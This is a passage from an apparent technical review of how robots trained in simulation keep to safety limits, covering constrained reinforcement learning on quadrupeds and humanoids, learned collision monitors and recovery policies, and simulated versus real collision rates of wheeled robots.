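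The numbers look smaller than Solo-12's partly because Kim and colleagues average over the robot's 12 joints, so a step with one joint out of range has a cost of 1/12, not 1. A torque cost of 0.002 could mean that all the joints were over the limit together 0.2% of the time, or that one joint at a time was over it 2.4% of the time. Similarly, the cost limit of 0.025 would allow one joint to be out of range 30% of the time. Raibo's record may therefore be better or worse than Solo-12's 0.5%, even before allowing for the different robots and terrain.

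Raibo's caution also carried over from one policy to another. Kim and colleagues imposed the limits on a teacher policy that had information available only in simulation, such as ground friction. The real robot ran a student policy, which had learned to copy the teacher's actions from ordinary sensor readings and had no cost limits of its own.

One reason for the comfortable margin may be the training method. Kim and colleagues maximise

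J(π) + Σ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)) / t

where dₖ is the limit for cost k, Cₖ is the policy's expected cost and t controls how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so training pushes the policy away before it gets there. P3O, the method from which N-P3O derives, stops pushing once the cost is within its limit. In simulation, P3O left Raibo's joint-angle cost at 0.025, exactly at the limit, while the logarithmic method left it at 0.015. A policy that finishes training with no margin is vulnerable to any error in the simulator, as the race car showed. Too much margin has a price as well. With t ten times smaller, the joint-angle cost fell to 0.004, but the robot followed its commanded speed less well.

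Kim and colleagues report only simulation results for their other eight limits, which include contact between the body and the ground, body height and tilt, foot slip and foot clearance. They also compared limits with ordinary reward design only in simulation. In a simple walking task trained for speed and low torque alone, the measure of unwanted body contact was 0.32. Adding a limit of 0.025 reduced it to 0.00, and the speed reward rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96. With a penalty instead of a limit, they had to raise its weight from 1 to 10,000 to get the same result. The hardware tests include no matched comparison like this one.

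### Limits broken on a wheeled quadruped

In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, using stricter limits than the hardware required. The robot's leg joints can turn at about 8 radians per second and apply about 100 Nm, but the limits in training were 6 radians per second and 75 Nm. Training aimed for no breaches of these limits.

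Before the hardware test, they compared training methods in simulation, using a legged robot called ANYmal C on flat ground with only the joint-speed limit. A policy trained without the limit broke it 533 times per episode. N-P3O reduced this to 0.49 and lost only about 3% of the reward. (The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), extends the comparison to three robot models.) The form of the cost also mattered. A fixed cost for each breach gave 0.53 breaches per episode, while a cost based on the square of the excess gave 2.77, though these were smaller. Training on the size of breaches but scoring their frequency, as Chane-Sane and colleagues did for both CaT and their version of N-P3O, may therefore make a method look worse than it would with a matching cost.

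On the real wheeled robot, the N-P3O policy and a policy trained with ordinary penalties both broke the joint-speed and torque limits at times, but Lee and colleagues report that neither broke the other limits. When the robot crossed a 20-centimetre block, the N-P3O policy slowed before stepping off. Its joints exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks, but torque stayed within its limit. The penalty policy sped up before the drop and broke the limits far more. Lee and colleagues also commanded both policies to walk sideways at 1 metre per second, which neither could reach because of hardware limits. The N-P3O policy took longer, slower strides, broke the joint-speed limit less often and followed the command slightly better, with an average error of 0.276 metres per second against 0.296.

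Lee and colleagues plot these breaches over time but give no overall violation rate for the hardware. Their baseline also had penalties for the same quantities, so the experiment compares two ways of teaching caution and can't show how much either one taught. Still, the real robot slowed down before a drop, which is recognisably careful behaviour.

The training limits were stricter than the motors' limits, so briefly exceeding them was not necessarily dangerous. A joint moving at 7 radians per second breaks its training limit but stays within what the motor can do. Lee and colleagues built this safety margin into their definition of harm, so the robot could exceed the limit slightly and still be safe. For the car, As and colleagues tried to create a margin by lowering the permitted total cost, but the real cost was still too high.

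### When the motor enforces the limit

Some limits hold on hardware whether or not the policy has learned them. An electric motor can't deliver its full torque at full speed, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, write the basic relation as

−V ≤ (R/Kₜ)τ + ω/Kᵥ ≤ V

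where V is the battery voltage, R the motor's resistance, τ its torque, ω its speed, and Kₜ and Kᵥ constants for the motor. When the motor is still, all the voltage can go into torque. The faster it turns, the less is left. A separate ceiling on torque protects the windings from burning out. Simulators often allow full torque at any speed up to a maximum, which describes a motor that doesn't exist.

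Shin and colleagues trained a control policy for KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram quadruped, in a simulator that limited torque to what the motors could produce. They also trained a policy without this limit. Both reached 6.5 metres per second in simulation. On a real treadmill, where success meant holding a speed for ten seconds, the policy trained with the limit again reached 6.5 metres per second. The other reached only 4.5 and fell at 5.

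Unlike a cost limit, this correction changes the simulated physics and adds no penalty for exceeding the motor's limits. The policy did learn to request impossible torques less often, but Shin and colleagues attribute this to an existing penalty on abrupt actions, which discouraged pointless requests. By the definition of caution used here, most of the gain is in task skill. The result shows that accounting for a torque limit can be necessary to do the task at all on hardware. A policy that ignores the limit loses speed and balance when the motor can't produce the requested torque, and a running robot that loses its balance can also be damaged.

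### Humanoids and energy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk within an energy limit. They calculated power at each step as the sum over the leg joints of the absolute value of torque times joint speed. For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. Another limit required the movements of the left and right sides to mirror each other. Collisions between the robot's own parts and excessive foot force were only penalised in the reward.

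The ECO paper reports that on the real robot, ECO used about 2.3 times less energy than a policy trained with an energy penalty and about 6 times less than a conventional controller that plans its movements from a model of the robot. It also describes lighter steps and less body shaking. An energy limit can give the robot some protection by reducing wear and keeping motors cool, but its main purpose is to extend battery life.

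Training became unstable when Huang and colleagues tried larger sets of limits that earlier work had used for quadrupeds. They concluded that a humanoid may have far fewer ways than a quadruped to walk within all the limits at once. However, Kim and colleagues simulated seven robots, including Atlas, a two-legged robot as tall as a person, and Atlas met all eleven of their limits. Their algorithm may have helped by temporarily loosening any limit that the current policy can't meet, and Atlas is very different in size from Huang and colleagues' humanoid. They tested Atlas only in simulation, so the result doesn't show that a humanoid can keep to eleven limits on hardware.

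Penalising energy use too strictly can also make a humanoid fall. In simulation, Huang and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty that Kim and colleagues use. With a small weight on the penalty, the robot exceeded the energy limit. With a weight ten times larger, it met the limit but episodes ended sooner, which Huang's team attributes to overly conservative behaviour. A humanoid needs to use energy to stay upright, whereas a quadruped that uses too little may just stand still.

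### What the limits protect

| Robot | Limits with hardware evidence | Limits without it | Main thing protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solo-12, Chane-Sane and colleagues | Torque | Foot force, knee and body contact | The robot |
| Raibo, Kim and colleagues | Joint angle, speed and torque | Body contact, tilt, foot slip and five others | The robot |
| Wheeled quadruped, Lee and colleagues | Joint speed and torque, both broken at times; others reported as kept | None | The robot |
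| Hound, Shin and colleagues | Motor torque and speed | None | The robot's motors and its balance |
| BRUCE, Huang and colleagues | Energy | Self-collision and foot force, which were only penalties | Battery life |

None of these limits was designed to protect a person nearby. The contact limits concern the robot's body, and the robots learned them in simulated worlds of slopes, steps and blocks. Raibo's controller had no camera and could not have detected a person before touching one. On the Solo-12 course, the robot's map came from a known arrangement of obstacles, so anyone who stepped onto the course would not have appeared on the map.

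Gentler steps and fewer falls may make a robot safer to stand beside, but a limit that protects the robot can also make it more dangerous to people. Training within its motors' limits let Hound run at 6.5 metres per second instead of 4.5, which more than doubles its kinetic energy in a collision.

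## Collision monitors and recovery policies on quadrupeds

A robot running at 3 metres per second covers a metre in a third of a second, so it has to detect obstacles and react quickly. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, ABS, that gives a Unitree Go1 two policies. One drives the robot towards a goal as fast as possible. The other, a *recovery policy*, takes over when a *safety monitor*, a learned estimate of danger, predicts that the fast policy will fail. He's team trained every part of the system in simulation, and the real robot reached 3.1 metres per second.

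### The four trained parts

The fast policy, called the agile policy, receives a goal position up to 7.5 metres ahead, joint readings, and the distances to obstacles along 11 horizontal rays covering the 90 degrees in front of the robot. Training rewards the policy for running fast and reaching the goal in time, and subtracts 100 points whenever the body or legs hit something. The training obstacles were upright cylinders 40 centimetres in radius, with up to eight in an area of 11 by 5 metres. Because of the collision penalty, this policy is already somewhat cautious before a monitor is added.

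The real Go1's depth camera produces images, so a second network converts each one into the 11 distances. This network learned from simulated images of objects in many shapes, with artificial noise added. Only it has to handle the flaws of a real camera, and a person can check its output by reading 11 numbers.

The safety monitor is the reach-avoid value network. Its inputs are the robot's velocity and turning rate, the goal position and the 11 distances. Its output V lies between −1 and 1, and a negative V predicts that the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. The network learns the relation

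V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

where s′ is the state one step later if the agile policy stays in control. The term ζ(s) is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise. The term l(s) = tanh(log(d/0.5)), where d is the distance to the goal in metres, is negative only within half a metre of the goal.

Suppose a robot passes through points 5, 2 and 0.4 metres from the goal, where l is 0.98, 0.88 and −0.22. If it touches nothing and stays at the goal, V at the last point is about −0.22. At 2 metres, V = max{−1, min{0.88, −0.22}} = −0.22, and V is also −0.22 at 5 metres. If the robot instead hits an obstacle at 2 metres, V there is 1, and V at 5 metres is max{−1, min{0.98, 1}} = 0.98. The collision therefore raises V at the earlier point, where the robot could still have avoided it.

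He and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy, so V predicts outcomes only for that policy. V also turns positive when the robot is about to get stuck before reaching its goal, even if it would hit nothing. They found that the sudden jump in ζ at a collision made V unreliable at the sides of obstacles. Letting ζ rise gradually over the ten steps before each collision reduced simulated collisions from 14.7% of runs to 5.7%.

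The recovery policy follows commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate as quickly as it can. It practised hard braking in training, where it started at up to 5.5 metres per second and received speed commands of at most 1.5. It may put its knees on the ground to slow down. It relies on the monitor to select a safe command because it doesn't detect obstacles itself.

### One encounter with an obstacle

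The agile policy controls the robot while V is below −0.05, and the recovery policy controls it otherwise. The threshold is slightly below zero to allow for errors in the network. Its exact value mattered little in simulation, where thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1 all gave collision rates between 4.3% and 5.8%.

Suppose the Go1 is running at 2.5 metres per second when someone pushes a stroller across its path. The values here are invented, but the steps are those of ABS:

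1. The camera image shows the stroller, and the predicted distance along the middle rays drops to 1.2 metres.
2. The monitor's output rises from −0.3 to 0.2, so the agile policy loses control.
3. The robot searches for a new velocity command. It feeds each candidate into the monitor in place of its actual velocity, and looks for one that brings V below −0.05 and leaves the robot as close as possible to the goal 0.05 seconds later. The result is 0.8 metres per second forwards while turning left.
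4. The recovery policy brakes and turns to match the command.
5. The robot repeats the calculation with each new set of readings. When V falls below −0.05 again, the agile policy resumes.

The search assumes that the robot will soon move as commanded, which is optimistic at high speed. The monitor was also trained on stationary obstacles, so at each moment it treats the stroller as fixed. He et al. warn that an object may still hit the robot if it moves faster than the recovery policy can.

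### Fewer collisions, more timeouts

He et al. compared ABS with the agile policy alone and with LAG, an agile policy trained with a collision cost limit of zero. They also tested LAG with the monitor and recovery policy added. The timeout column shows the remainder after successes and collisions.

| Simulation | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
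| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| ABS | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| LAG | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| LAG with monitor | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The monitor in ABS reduced collisions by 16 percentage points but increased timeouts by 14 points, so the success rate hardly changed. For people nearby, a robot that fails to arrive is safer than one that crashes. He et al. report that the policy fails easily when dense obstacles form a dead end.

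ABS was also faster than LAG and collided less often. The LAG policy was about 40% slower than the plain agile policy but still collided in one in eleven runs, despite its cost limit of zero. He et al. argue that a cost limit or a different penalty weight only trades speed against safety, while a separate monitor can improve that tradeoff.

### Thirty runs with the monitor on and off

The real Go1 made ten runs with each method on each of three courses. Every run without a collision counted as a success, so there were no timeouts.

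| Collisions in 10 runs, and time taken | ABS | Agile policy alone | LAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dim, narrow corridor | 1, 5.91 s | 3, 5.06 s | 2, 6.80 s |
| Hall with furniture | 0, 4.75 s | 3, 3.74 s | 1, 6.13 s |
| Playground with few obstacles | 0, 4.46 s | 1, 4.15 s | 1, 6.05 s |
| Collisions in all 30 runs | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Because the monitor is separate from the agile policy, the same policy could run on the same courses with and without it. The drop from seven collisions to one is therefore a direct estimate of what the monitor and recovery policy contributed on hardware. The Solo-12 tests had no equivalent, because training had built the torque limit into the policy's behaviour, where it can't be switched off. The comparison doesn't measure all of the robot's learned caution, because the agile policy was also trained with a collision penalty, and no agile policy trained without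 one ran on these courses.

Thirty runs is also a small sample. If the monitor made no difference, a gap as wide as one collision against seven would turn up about one time in twenty. The gap between ABS and LAG, one collision against four, could easily be chance.

The rest of the hardware evidence for ABS is video and photographs. The *Agile But Safe* project page has clips from a corridor, a furnished hall, grass and snow. Photographs from He and colleagues show the robot dodging a swinging leg and a moving stroller, carrying a 12-kilogram load equal to its own weight, and recovering after being kicked or hit by a ball. These demonstrations show that the robot can do these things, but they don't measure how often it fails.

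The agile policy lost some skill in transfer, as its top speed fell from 4.0 metres per second in simulation to 3.1 on the robot. Its collision rates were similar, at 21.7% in simulation and 23% on hardware, but the courses were different, so the similar rates are not evidence that its caution transferred intact.

### The trembling robot and the falling robot

He and colleagues single out two of their training techniques as critical for transfer. The first, illusion, replaces the reading of any ray that reaches well past the goal with a random shorter distance, but never one nearer than the goal. Without it, the real robot sometimes trembled near walls, which it had never encountered in simulation. The second, ERFI-50, applies random torques to the simulated joints to mimic the differences between real and simulated motors. Without it, the robot hit its head on the ground while running.

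The trembling seems to come from the robot's learned caution. It had trained to avoid isolated cylinders, and a long wall probably produced distance readings unlike any it had seen in simulation, even when the wall was beyond the goal and not in the way. Illusion would teach it to ignore such readings. He's team does not report testing this explanation on a policy trained without the collision penalty. If that policy also trembled, the fault would lie in how the network handles unfamiliar input generally.

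The fall looks like a failure of skill. The real motors responded differently from the simulated ones, so the robot could no longer run properly. Training did penalize head contact as a collision, but a robot has to stay on its feet to reach the goal, so the task reward alone would teach it not to fall. The two faults had different remedies, one in what the robot sees and the other in how its joints respond. He and colleagues don't report how often either fault occurred.

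### When the floor changes

An independent test of ABS produced a less favourable result. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) ran the agile policy on a Go1 through a maze of walls and round obstacles, then repeated the test with an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle. They compared runs with no monitor, with the ABS monitor and with their own monitor, OCR.

| Collisions in 10 runs, same agile policy | Dry floor | Oily floor |
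| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 1 | 9 |
| ABS monitor | 1 | 8 |
| OCR monitor | 0 | 1 |

On the dry floor there was only one collision to prevent, too few to judge either monitor. On the oily floor the ABS monitor made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues observed that it intervened too late, after the robot had begun to drift. None of its inputs measures grip, and it had learned how the agile policy fares on simulated floors. On oil, the same speed and distance to a wall were much more dangerous than in training.

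OCR used the ABS recovery policy to carry out its commands, and nine of its ten runs on the oil had no collisions, so the recovery policy doesn't seem to have been the weak part. The difference was in when the recovery policy took over and which commands it received.

OCR models the robot as a simple car that moves and turns exactly as commanded. It continually compares where that car would have ended up over the last two seconds with where the robot actually is. If the command was 1.5 metres per second and the robot covered 2.4 metres instead of 3, the error is 0.6 metres, or 0.3 metres per second. OCR computes a cautious bound on recent errors and assumes that an error of that size will push the robot in the worst possible direction. Its network learned safe distances from 1,000 randomly generated maps, on which Lin's team could calculate the exact answer for the simple car. OCR intervenes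 when the predicted margin drops to 0.49 metres. Lin's team chose this threshold so that the network would overestimate the margin by more than 0.49 metres in at most 1% of their validation data.

OCR also works with controllers that are new to it. Lin and colleagues tested it on three controllers with some obstacle avoidance of their own, including the ABS agile policy. Together these collided in 11 of 30 dry runs without OCR and 1 of 30 with it. On the oily floor, the count fell from 28 to 4.

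In 100 simulated runs with unusual loads and floor friction, the ABS monitor was active 3% of the time, and the agile policy collided in 20% of runs, compared with 25% without a monitor. OCR was active 59% of the time and reduced collisions to 9% of runs, but average speed fell from 2.10 to 1.22 metres per second. It is hard to tell how much of that intervention was necessary, even from a complete log, because the log doesn't show what the agile policy would have done if the recovery policy hadn't taken over.

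OCR was too cautious to be useful in narrow real corridors without changes, so Lin's team switched off the 0.49-metre margin there and ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. They also describe how OCR can fail. A new patch of oil takes time to affect the two-second estimate, and the robot can crash before the estimate changes. Delays and position errors on real hardware can look like slipping, which makes the estimate too large and can stall the robot. The 1% calibration figure applies to the validation maps and may not hold in a real building.

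Another weakness of ABS is that its agile policy and its monitor both rely on distances that one network estimates from images. ABS's hardware collision happened in the dim corridor when that network failed to detect an object, so the monitor could not correct the policy's error. A monitor with its own sensor would be less vulnerable to such failures.

*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, a 2025 successor to ABS, gives both the agile policy and the monitor an estimate of physical conditions such as friction and load. In real tests, including on slippery floors and with unknown loads of up to 8 kilograms, the system had a collision rate 2.36 times lower than ABS and was 19.8% faster. If these tests comprised only a few dozen runs, as the earlier ones did, that ratio depends on a handful of collisions.

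### Training the backup against an opponent

ABS trains its recovery policy to follow commands. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a backup policy to avoid danger directly, alongside a performance policy that learns the task. It adds a training stage called the Lab between the first simulator and the real world, which is more realistic and more safety-critical than the first simulator. In the Lab, the monitor overrides unsafe actions while the performance policy continues to learn. Hsu and colleagues tested the resulting quadruped, which finds its way through rooms using a camera, in ten real indoor spaces.

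They also calculate a lower bound, between 70% and 90%, on the expected performance and safety of their policies in environments they haven't seen. The bound is more informative than the usual claim that a policy generalises, but it holds only if the new environments resemble those used to calculate it. A bound of 80% allows failure in up to one environment in five, which is far too often for a robot that could injure someone.

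*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) goes further by training the backup policy against a simulated adversary, which pushes the robot and alters its physics within set bounds to make it fail. Both improve together during training. On the real robot, a physics simulator runs alongside the controller. Before each proposed action, it simulates the robot taking that action once, with the backup policy then facing the adversary. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

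A match against the worst opponent is enough in principle, because a robot that survives it would survive all the others. However, the learned adversary only approximates the worst opponent, and the protection does not cover forces outside the adversary's bounds. Within those bounds, the approach avoids the averaging problem of ordinary domain randomization. Nguyen and colleagues report that it worked better than alternatives on two real quadrupeds when people tugged at them or the ground differed from the simulation. The filter models all 36 variables of the robot's state, so unlike OCR it can protect against falls as well as collisions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies similar adversarial training to competing robots, using the opposing robot as the adversary.

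Reach-avoid monitors can miss failures that happen after a robot reaches its goal, which matters more for jumping than for running. In the ABS formula, once a robot is at its goal and l is −0.22, V can't rise above −0.22 unless there is a collision at that moment. Even if the robot falls over one step later, V stays at −0.22, because min{−0.22, 1} is −0.22. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) also requires the robot to stay safe after it arrives. In its tests, in simulation and on hardware, a Unitree Go2 jumps a 25-centimetre gap. A reach-avoid filter often got the robot across but left it liable to fail on landing, while the new filter had a much higher rate of crossing, landing safely and remaining safe. The researchers score crossing and safe landing separately, so a robot that crosses and then crashes doesn't count as a success.

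## Collision rates of wheeled robots trained in simulation

A wheeled robot can scrape past a table without falling, so any distance it keeps from furniture must come largely from training that penalises contact or from a safeguard that engineers add afterwards. Several of the physical tests below use both, which makes it hard to measure how much of the robot's caution was learned.

### Fifteen searches by a TurtleBot4

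Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to find a named object, such as a laptop, using a colour camera. At each step the robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 45 degrees, tilt its camera or declare that it has finished. Researchers usually count a search as a success if the object is in view and within 1.5 metres at the end, even if the robot hit something on the way. Wang and colleagues also required that the robot hit nothing. They call the share of searches that meet this standard the collision-free success rate.

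Penalising collisions from the start of training often makes a policy timid, because it learns to hold back before it has learned to search. Wang and colleagues therefore split training into two stages:

1. For the first million simulated episodes, collisions cost nothing. The robot learns to search, while a second network, the collision predictor, learns to estimate from camera images the probability that the next forward step will hit something. If it predicts 0.9 and the robot does collide, its error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the robot doesn't collide, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.
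2. For the next two million episodes, each collision costs 0.5 points of reward. The predictor stops learning, and the policy receives its estimate as an extra input.

In AI2-THOR, a set of 120 simulated rooms, two-stage training with a collision predictor raised the collision-free success rate of TDANet, the navigation model that later ran on the real robot, from 53.5% to 60.5%. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on another model, L-sTDE. Its collision-free success rate was 60.0% with ordinary training, 61.2% with a collision penalty from the start, 63.3% with two stages but no predictor, and 65.3% with the full method. The penalty from the start was only 0.1 points, which may partly explain why it helped so little.

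Four versions of TDANet ran on a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled research robot, with no further training. Each version made five searches in each of three cluttered indoor spaces.

| Version | Collision-free successes |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0 of 15 |
| Collision penalty from the start | 1 of 15 |
| Two stages, no collision estimate | 4 of 15 |
| Two stages, with collision estimate | 12 of 15 |

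The full method succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, 80 percentage points above the baseline, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

For these tests, Wang and colleagues also added a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor that the policy had not used in simulation. They explain that it separates the robot's decisions from its camera's errors. They do not state whether all four versions had it. Only the full version's policy has a working input for collision estimates, so the LiDAR probably could not have affected how the other three steered.

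The switch from camera to laser warnings changes how much of the gain counts as learned caution. Training alone raised the number of successes from 0 to 4. The rise from 4 to 12 combines a policy that had learned to respond to warnings with a laser that probably gave better warnings than the camera. In simulation, adding camera-based warnings to two-stage training improved L-sTDE by 2 percentage points. On the robot, adding warnings improved TDANet by 53 points. The models and rooms differ, but the laser is the most likely reason for a jump of that size. The learned response to warnings seems to have transferred, but it remains doubtful whether the learned ability to detect danger through a camera does. Wang and colleagues list better camera-based prediction as future work. Running the full version with its original camera predictor would have shown how much the laser contributed.

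The baseline's score of 0 is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues attribute it to poor collision awareness, but a robot that touched nothing and never found the laptop would also score 0.

### A safe mode for emergencies

Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) made an earlier and much more confident claim about transfer, also based on distance readings. In *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained groups of simulated robots to avoid each other without communicating. Each robot's policy converted its own distance readings directly into a speed and a turning rate. They write that the policy "does not suffer from the sim-to-real gap", which they attribute to its choice of inputs. A wall two metres away gives nearly the same laser reading in a simulator and in a building, whereas a simulated photograph rarely looks quite like a real one.

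Fan and colleagues tested their policy on physical robots in several settings. In one test, the robots were square and twice the size of the round ones in simulation, and the researchers describe their paths as smooth and safe. In another, several robots shared a warehouse without a map, using radio beacons to tell roughly where their goals were. In a third, a single robot moved through a dense crowd of walking people without getting stuck. The researchers report that the policy needed no fine-tuning for any of the robots.

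The learned policy drove the robot only part of the time, however. Fan and colleagues combined it with conventional control because a learned policy comes with no guarantee of safety. The robot uses its sensor readings to classify its surroundings as simple, complex or an emergency. In simple surroundings, a standard feedback controller drives it towards the goal. In complex ones, such as a crowd, the learned policy takes over. In an emergency, a separate safe policy takes control.

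The learned policy hands over control when a mistake would be most likely to cause a collision. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the claim about the simulation gap harder to interpret, because a good safety record for the whole system could hide the policy's errors. He and colleagues avoided this problem with their quadruped by running the same fast policy over the same courses with and without its safeguard.

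### The best simulated entry came last on hardware

A larger body matters more when the gaps are only slightly wider than the robot. The BARN Challenge, a contest at a yearly robotics conference, tests navigation through such gaps. Every team programs the same wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal with a laser scanner, to cross a dense field of obstacles quickly without touching any. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest, which had a simulated round and then a physical final.

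In the simulated round, each entry made ten runs on each of 50 new courses. A run without a collision earned between 0.125 and 0.25 points, depending on its speed, and any other run earned nothing. Since no run could earn more than 0.25 points, an entry that averaged 0.2415 must have finished at least 96.6% of its runs (0.2415/0.25) without a collision.

| Entry | Method | Simulated score | Lowest possible simulated success rate | Physical successes |
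| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temple University | Learned policy | 0.2415 | 96.6% | 2 of 9 |
| University of Texas at Austin | Classical planning | 0.2310 | 92.4% | 8 of 9 |
| University of Virginia | Rules for steering into gaps | 0.2200 | 88.0% | 4 of 9 |

The organisers built three physical courses from about 200 cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of room around the robot. At first none of the three systems, including the two with no learned policy, could finish a run without a collision. The organisers then changed the rules to give each team 30 minutes to adjust its system on each course. The teams made five timed runs per course, and only the best three counted. The physical results in the table therefore make all three systems look better than they were. The Texas team, for example, used its spare runs to try going faster, and most of those runs ended in collisions.

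The Temple policy had learned to avoid fixed objects and moving people in a simulated lobby with 34 pedestrians. It trained on a Turtlebot2, which is smaller than the Jackal used in the physical contest. Most of its physical collisions were light grazes along the side, and the team suspected that a smaller robot might have got through. The policy may have learned to leave enough room for a narrower body. But the same policy succeeded at least 96.6% of the time in the simulated contest, which also used a Jackal, so the difference in size can't be the whole explanation. The team also pointed out that some of the simulated courses were open, while the physical courses were all tight.

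The result also reflects which systems people could adjust on the spot. The Texas team spent about 20 minutes of each session adjusting its planner's settings. Retraining the Temple policy would have taken far too much data, so on the last two courses the Temple team added a simple backup that turned the robot towards open space whenever it came too close to a box. This helped in some places, but the team could not find settings that worked along a whole course. The organisers also tried a widely used standard planner, which was safer than the teams' systems but often got stuck.

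By the following year, Temple's team had shifted its focus to the gap between simulation and hardware, and its simulated score fell, according to *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023). Four of the ten teams beat the best baseline in simulation that year, up from one of five. The organisers of the third contest wrote in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) that the problem was still "far away from being solved".

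### What a simulator does when a robot hits a wall

A run in the BARN simulation failed if the robot collided with anything. Many other simulations let the robot continue after a collision, and some let it slide along the obstacle. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how much this matters in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors.

Kadian and colleagues trained nine navigation policies and ran them on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles. They also scanned the room in 3D and repeated every run in the simulated copy, with the same starting points and goals. The 405 physical runs took about 40 hours. Each policy received one simulated score and one real score, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two across the nine policies. A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in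 a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

| Simulator settings | Correlation for success | Correlation for success and path length combined | Pairs of policies in the wrong order, by the combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding on, as in a 2019 Habitat contest | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

When the simulator let robots slide along walls, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their results on the real robot varied widely. The policies had learned to exploit sliding by driving into a wall at an angle and sliding along it to come out further on. The simulator measured the robot's path as a straight line between the two positions, even if that line passed through the wall. On the real LoCoBot, bump sensors stopped the robot when it touched something.

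The improved correlation would probably be lower for a new set of policies, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and kept the one that best matched the real results of these same nine policies. It is also a poor measure of caution. A real run could include up to 40 collisions and still count as a success, so the figure of 0.844 concerns which policies arrive more often. Even if the correlation compared collision rates, a simulator that reported exactly half of every policy's true rate would score perfectly. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for robot arms picking up objects, but that comparison also uses task success, so it has the same limitations.

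Switching off sliding made the simulator better at predicting real-world performance, but the experiment doesn't show that it produced better robots. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. Yet in their physical tests, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the combined score, while the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so the difference in scores may not be due to sliding alone.

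Pham and colleagues tested how sliding along obstacles affects collisions by running each of their six instruction-following agents on the same 1,839 simulated routes, first letting it slide and then blocking it on contact. They counted an agent as stuck if it gave five forward commands in a row without moving.

| Agent | Success, sliding / blocking | Successes with contact (dirty), sliding / blocking | Runs with a stuck episode, sliding / blocking |
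| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniNav | 67.5% / 31.4% | 56.8% / 48.4% | 5.3% / 70.5% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% / 50.5% | 41.7% / 42.3% | 5.4% / 44.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% / 41.5% | 40.2% / 31.8% | 4.2% / 43.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% / 27.7% | 38.5% / 17.6% | 5.7% / 43.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% / 12.1% | 40.9% / 23.3% | 6.3% / 68.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% / 10.4% | 41.5% / 20.9% | 5.1% / 63.4% |

When the simulator let robots slide along obstacles, the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest share of dirty successes, meaning successful runs in which the robot touched something. For five of the six agents, that share fell when contact blocked the robot instead. The agents were no more careful, but robots that touched something often got stuck, so fewer of their runs counted as successes. Blocking turned 44–91% of the dirty successes into failures, compared with 11–42% of the clean ones.

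All of these figures come from simulation. A contact means that the simulator cut a forward movement short because its map showed no open floor ahead. The figures do not include force or speed, so a brush against a curtain and a crash into a glass door would count the same.

The collision rule also determines whether avoiding contact helps a robot complete its task. Pham and colleagues added a guard that vetoes a forward step if the depth camera shows that it would end within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, or if the same step has already failed from the same spot. When the simulator blocked the robot on contact, the guard removed 62–98% of the steps with contact and raised success by 6.9–29.3 percentage points across five agents. When the simulator let the robot slide, the guard still removed most of the contact, but success barely changed. Training in a simulator that blocks should therefore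 give a policy some incentive to stay clear of walls even without a collision penalty, while training in one that allows sliding may not.

Training usually ends an episode at the first collision and restarts the robot somewhere else, so the robot gets little practice in the tight places where it fails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, penalised every collision but ended the episode only at the second. In a simulated layout new to the robot, success without collision rose from 74% to 80%. Allowing 50 collisions gave worse results than the usual practice. In a related result, Solo-12 could not learn when any breach ended all future reward.

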